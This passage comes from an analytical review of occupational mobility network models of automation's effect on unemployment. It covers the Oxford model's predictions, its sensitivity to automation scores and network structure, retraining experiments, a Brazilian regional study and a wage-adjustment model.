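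These measures are not automation levels either. According to the review, they describe tasks as work is organized today, leave out costs and the likelihood of adoption, and have no agreed meaning. High exposure may mean that a job disappears or that the worker becomes more productive.

By September 2025, the review had collected mixed evidence on actual employment. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in 11 exposed occupations, and could rule out effects larger than about 1%. In US payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, while employment among experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. On one large freelance platform, demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50% relative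 to its expected trend, while demand for chatbot development nearly tripled.

The review also covers Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that US companies adopting generative AI hired fewer junior staff but did not increase separations. This is further evidence that the Oxford model relies too much on separations when demand falls. A shock that mainly reduces hiring would also most affect people starting their careers, whom the model leaves out.

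### Demand from other sources

The formulas for hiring and separation don't refer to automation, so researchers can replace Frey and Osborne's scores with any other forecast of demand by occupation. *Employment dynamics in a rapid decarbonization of the US power sector* (2025) provides one such forecast, for a 95% cut in the sector's emissions before 2035. It combines an occupational mobility network with an input-output model, which traces how spending in one industry creates demand in others. Building solar farms, for example, requires manufactured parts and transport as well as electricians.

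The resulting path has three phases and is very different from an S-shaped curve. During a scale-up from 2023 to 2034, 12 new jobs appear elsewhere for every job lost in an industry. A scale-down begins once construction is largely complete, and a low-carbon steady state follows. Few occupations grow throughout. Employers may struggle to find skilled workers during the scale-up, and some of the workers they attract may have trouble finding other jobs during the scale-down. The total number of jobs also changes, but only modestly relative to the whole US labour market, and exports of clean energy technology could soften the decline.

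Here the demand forecast is based on planned investment and recorded purchases between industries, a firmer basis than a probability of automation used as a share of working hours. *Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* (2025) applies a similar hiring mechanism to forecasts that differ by region as well as occupation. Its network of past job moves has a strong regional structure, so a vacancy in a suitable occupation may be in a region where the worker is unlikely to move. The Oxford model assumes that workers can take a job anywhere in the country.

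## What the model predicts for unemployment, and how far to trust it

In the Frey and Osborne scenario, unemployment on the real network rises from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7% and then declines. On the complete network, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find a rise from 4.1% to only 4.7%. In a labour force of 150 million, these increases are about 2.1 million and 0.9 million people. Limits on movement between occupations therefore more than double the extra unemployment that automation causes. The gap is smaller in relative terms, with unemployment rising by 27% on the real network and 15% on the complete one, because the complete network starts with lower unemployment.

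Long-term unemployment rises from 2.1% to about 2.6% on the real network before falling back, while on the complete network it stays close to 1.0%. Automation adds to total unemployment even on the complete network, because everyone who loses a job spends at least one step out of work. But displaced workers on the complete network can apply for vacancies in any occupation, so few of them are still unemployed after 27 weeks. On the real network, many of the occupations that displaced workers are most likely to move into are also shrinking.

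These are moderate increases for a scenario in which some occupations almost disappear. By comparison, US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. The model spreads most of the change over a decade, and a typical job search in it lasts around five months, so only a small share of all displaced workers are unemployed at any one time.

### Lower unemployment after the transition

After the automation shock, unemployment on the real network settles at 5.10%, slightly below its starting level of 5.28%, a difference of about a quarter of a million people. The number of jobs, the turnover rates and the links between occupations stay the same, and unemployment on the complete network shows no noticeable change. The fall must therefore come from how jobs are distributed across the real network.

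According to the researchers, this happens because neighbouring occupations tend to have similar automation levels. Automation therefore moves jobs into a smaller, more densely linked set of occupations, where people who lose a job in one can more easily fill a vacancy in another.

In their preprint, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the automation levels among the 464 occupations. This kept the same mix of levels but removed the similarity between neighbours. In all five random versions, unemployment ended higher than in the original scenario, and the lasting fall disappeared. They then sorted the automation levels from lowest to highest and assigned them to occupations in the order of their official codes, which place similar occupations together. This made neighbours similar again, and the lasting fall returned.

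The sorted version is harder to interpret than the random ones because US occupation codes begin with managers and professionals and end with production and transport workers. Assigning the lowest levels first therefore favours much the same occupations as Frey and Osborne's scores do. The lasting fall might depend specifically on growth in that part of the network. Running the same test with the levels in descending order would show whether clustering alone can produce the fall.

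### Equal risk, unequal unemployment

For each occupation, the researchers add up the unemployed over all the steps of the 30-year shock and divide by the occupation's total labour force over the same steps. They compare this average with the rate before the shock. The average understates unemployment in the worst years because it includes the quiet early and late years.

On the complete network, an occupation's automation level fully determines the percentage change in its unemployment, but on the real network, unemployment can change very differently in two equally automated occupations. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have a probability of computerization of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by 17% among pharmacy aides. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the fall to how easily pharmacy aides can move into growing occupations. Many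 of these are presumably in health care, where most of Frey and Osborne's scores are low.

Long-term unemployment reacts more strongly than total unemployment because it depends on failing to find a job several times in a row. Someone with a 30% chance of finding a job in each step has a 24% chance of failing four times in a row. If the chance per step rises to 40%, the chance of four failures falls to 13%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In the preprint, total unemployment among proofreaders rises by 17% while their long-term unemployment falls by 6%, because they lose jobs more often but find new ones sooner.

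The preprint's results for individual occupations show how loosely risk and outcome are connected:

| Occupation | Probability of computerization | Unemployment before the shock | Change in unemployment | Change in long-term unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tool cutting setters and operators | 0.90 | 2.8% | +62% | +297% |
| Cashiers | 0.90 | 9.1% | +33% | +40% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.90 | 8.0% | +16% | +11% |
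| Statistical technicians | 0.66 | 3.0% | −3% | −22% |
| Electricians | 0.15 | 3.7% | +1% | +5% |
| Childcare workers | 0.08 | 5.0% | +3% | +7% |

Part of the spread among the first three occupations comes from measuring changes relative to each occupation's starting unemployment rate. Machine tool setters start with low unemployment, so a 62% increase adds only about 1.7 percentage points. Cashiers start at 9.1%, so their 33% increase adds more, 3.0 points.

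The last three rows confirm the prediction that the researchers used to introduce the model, that statistical technicians do better than their risk suggests and childcare workers do worse. Childcare workers' unemployment rises by only about 0.15 percentage points, but without competition from displaced workers, they could have expected a clear improvement. Compliance officers have the same risk score as childcare workers, 0.08, and their long-term unemployment falls by 30%.

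In the preprint, unemployment among electricians falls at first because demand for them is growing and employers open more vacancies. It rises as automation continues and people who lose their jobs in nearby occupations apply for those vacancies. Roofers and construction labourers, with scores of 0.90 and 0.88, are plausible sources of this competition. The 30-year average of +1% hides both the fall and the rise, and anyone judging by the first few years would expect the wrong outcome.

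In the model, an occupation's long-run prospects can differ from its prospects during the transition. Unemployment among lawyers and judges falls during the shock but then settles above its original level. Among sales representatives, whose jobs are at high risk of automation, unemployment rises during the shock and then returns to roughly its original level.

### Low pay and the choice of scores

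The researchers measure an occupation's network effect as the percentage change in its unemployment on the real network minus the change on the complete one. If unemployment rises by 30% on the real network and 20% on the complete one, the network effect is +10 percentage points, and the occupation's position in the network makes automation worse for its workers.

In the Frey and Osborne scenario, network effects are more likely to harm low-paid occupations, while almost all highly paid ones do better on the real network than on the complete one. *How does automation affect your employment prospects?* (2021), an article by the Oxford researchers for the Institute for the Future of Work, explains that low-paid occupations at high risk tend to cluster together, so someone who loses a job in one will mostly find openings in others like it.

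This result depends on the scores as well as the network. Frey and Osborne generally gave low-paid occupations higher scores, so work shrinks in the clusters of low-paid occupations. In the machine-learning scenario, where scores have almost no relation to pay, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find no significant correlation between network effects and wages. The network alone therefore does not consistently disadvantage low-paid workers.

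Total unemployment stays flat in the machine-learning scenario, but the effect varies by occupation. In the preprint, machinists and avionics technicians both have an automation level of 0.70, yet long-term unemployment rises slightly among machinists and falls by more than 20% among the technicians.

Changing the automation-risk scores reverses the prediction for some occupations. Frey and Osborne gave travel agents a score of 0.10. In the preprint, travel agents' long-term unemployment falls by 39% in the main scenario, which uses Frey and Osborne's scores, but rises by 12% in the machine-learning scenario. The corresponding figures are −48% and +12% for morticians, and −37% and +9% for clergy. The main scenario's prediction for travel agents is doubtful, because by 2024 Frey and Osborne themselves had come to expect the occupation to vanish. The Oxford researchers acknowledge in the IFOW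 article that their results depend strongly on estimates of automation risk, which are highly uncertain.

### Faster automation and fewer jobs

Other checks keep Frey and Osborne's scores but change the length of the shock or the period measured. A 20-year shock raised total and long-term unemployment more than the original 30-year shock did, and a 40-year shock raised both less. When the researchers measured unemployment only over the steepest part of the transition, occupations with high automation levels did worse than over the whole period and those with low levels tended to do better, but the overall pattern was similar.

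A change in total labour demand makes more difference. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the scenario with total demand ending 5% higher and 5% lower, and unemployment fell with more jobs and rose with fewer. Results for individual occupations remained strongly correlated with those from the main scenario, but changed most for occupations with low automation levels. Automation in the main scenario mostly harms people in exposed occupations, while a general loss of jobs also harms people whose work is hard to automate.

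In a labour force of 150 million, a 5% fall in demand permanently removes 7.5 million jobs, more than three times the 2.1 million rise in unemployment at the peak of the main scenario. The forecast for total unemployment therefore depends more on the assumption that the number of jobs stays constant than on the details of the network. The network matters more for predicting who becomes unemployed.

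As a further check, the researchers calculated each occupation's unemployment rate at every step and averaged the rates, instead of pooling the whole period. The two methods gave similar results for nearly all occupations. The results differed for small occupations with high automation levels, where unemployment rates become very high once few people still have jobs. The alternative measure may be more realistic for workers who remain attached to a disappearing occupation.

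### Adding links through retraining

To simulate retraining, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues added links between pairs of occupations that share work activities. In each pair, automation substantially raises long-term unemployment in one occupation and lowers it in the other. The added links reduced the harm from automation by letting displaced workers apply where they face less competition.

The mechanism is sound, because retraining sends applicants to some employers whose vacancies would otherwise attract none. But the experiment assumes that retraining succeeds and costs nothing, and that employers treat a newly trained applicant exactly like an experienced one. It is also unclear how many people would use a new link between occupations, since shared activities explain only about 9% of the variation in recorded moves. And the researchers chose which pairs of occupations to link after seeing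 which occupations would gain and lose, whereas a government would have to rely on a forecast.

The researchers advise governments to direct training and employment support to people likely to face long unemployment, even if their jobs are not the most exposed to automation. In the preprint, they give the example that retraining would help machinists more than avionics technicians. This advice holds under both sets of scores. In the Frey and Osborne scenario, long-term unemployment rises by 47% among machinists and by 8% among the technicians, although the technicians have a slightly higher probability of computerization. Advice that holds in both scenarios is a better basis for policy than a ranking from one, but both scenarios use the same network and would share any error in it.

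Targeting support in this way requires accurate predictions for individual occupations, but the article reports no comparison of its occupation-level predictions with later unemployment records. Even the model's unemployment rates before automation give reason for doubt. In the preprint, they are 7.2% for elementary and middle school teachers and 6.0% for registered nurses, both above the model's average of 5.3%. Actual unemployment among teachers and nurses is normally well below the national average.

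These rates seem to reflect the size of the occupations. The occupations that start above 7%, such as cashiers, retail salespersons, truck drivers and schoolteachers, all have more than two million workers, while most small occupations start at around 3%. A likely cause is the application rule, which counts an occupation's size twice and so sends too many people to the largest occupations. Turnover cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for every occupation in the model. Counting size twice could also affect the predictions for automation, by making large growing occupations look more crowded than they would be. It might also explain why unemployment among lawyers and judges ends higher after their occupation has grown.

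### Where the jobs are

*Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* drops the assumption that people will move anywhere in the country for work. Its network has a separate node for each of 409 occupations in each of 16 regions, with links based on job moves recorded between 2011 and 2019. The records cover only formal employment, about two thirds of the Brazilian labour force.

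The study simulates the years 2018 to 2030 under two growth paths, one with faster productivity growth in manufacturing and the other with faster productivity growth in agriculture. Labour demand comes from a separate economic model. Both paths move jobs between occupations, so they test the same mechanism as an automation scenario, though neither is one. The effects on total unemployment are fairly small. Compared with a baseline that has no extra productivity growth, unemployment rises in 53% of the occupation-region pairs on the manufacturing path and 59% on the agricultural path.

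An occupation's position in the network also affects its unemployment. On the manufacturing path, demand changes by similar amounts for textile workers and clothing machinists in São Paulo. Unemployment hardly changes among textile workers, because they can move to other occupations, but it rises among machinists, because the occupations closest to theirs are also shrinking. When the researchers linked all pairs of occupations equally, such differences mostly disappeared.

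Differences between occupations account for 43% of the variation in unemployment outcomes on the manufacturing path and 46% on the agricultural path, while differences between regions account for little. The scenarios applied the same productivity gains in every region, which made large regional differences unlikely, so this result is limited evidence for leaving geography out of the model. A technology that closed one region's main employers could have a much more local effect. Roughly half of the variation also comes from particular combinations of occupation and region, so a national forecast for an occupation could be right on average and still mislead a local employment office.

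The lowest-paid workers do worst on both paths. Among agricultural, forestry and fisheries workers, average unemployment rises by 1.9 percentage points on the manufacturing path and 4.1 points on the agricultural one. It rises even on the agricultural path because more productive farms need fewer workers, and those workers have few other occupations they can move into. Among professionals in the sciences and arts, unemployment falls on both paths. These results give the Oxford finding about low pay some support that does not depend on Frey and Osborne's scores. However, they partly reflect the choice of scenarios, since both reduce demand for agricultural workers.

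### When wages can adjust

In the Oxford model, an occupation's employment target doesn't depend on what its workers are paid. If the target falls, people lose their jobs even if they would have accepted lower pay to keep them. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) instead studies how automation and AI change wages when workers can respond by moving to other occupations.

The central quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily workers shift between two occupations when relative pay changes. In Fan's model, it declines as the distance between the occupations' skills increases. In a revised version from December 2025, Fan estimates the model for the United States and places 306 occupations on three dimensions: cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill.

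If automation reduces demand for one occupation but not for similar ones, some workers move to the similar occupations, and the resulting scarcity supports the wages of those who stay. If automation also reduces demand for the similar occupations, workers have no better option among them, so most stay and their wages fall. Fan finds that automation and AI are both concentrated in occupations with similar skills. They therefore cause limited shifts in employment but significant differences in wages, and mobility remains limited during the transition.

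Fan and the Oxford researchers agree that clustering traps workers but disagree about how it harms them. In the Oxford model, employment shifts by a fixed amount and clustering leads to long searches for work. In Fan's, many of the same workers would keep their jobs at lower pay. To the extent that wages adjust, the Oxford model overstates unemployment and leaves out the losses of people who never become unemployed. Employers are often slow to cut pay, so the Oxford model may fit the first years of a shock better, and Fan's the longer run.

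AI resembles earlier automation in this clustering, but it may affect different people. Two of the newer measures suggest that exposure to AI rises with pay. If so, the workers whose nearest alternatives are also shrinking would more often be well-paid professionals.
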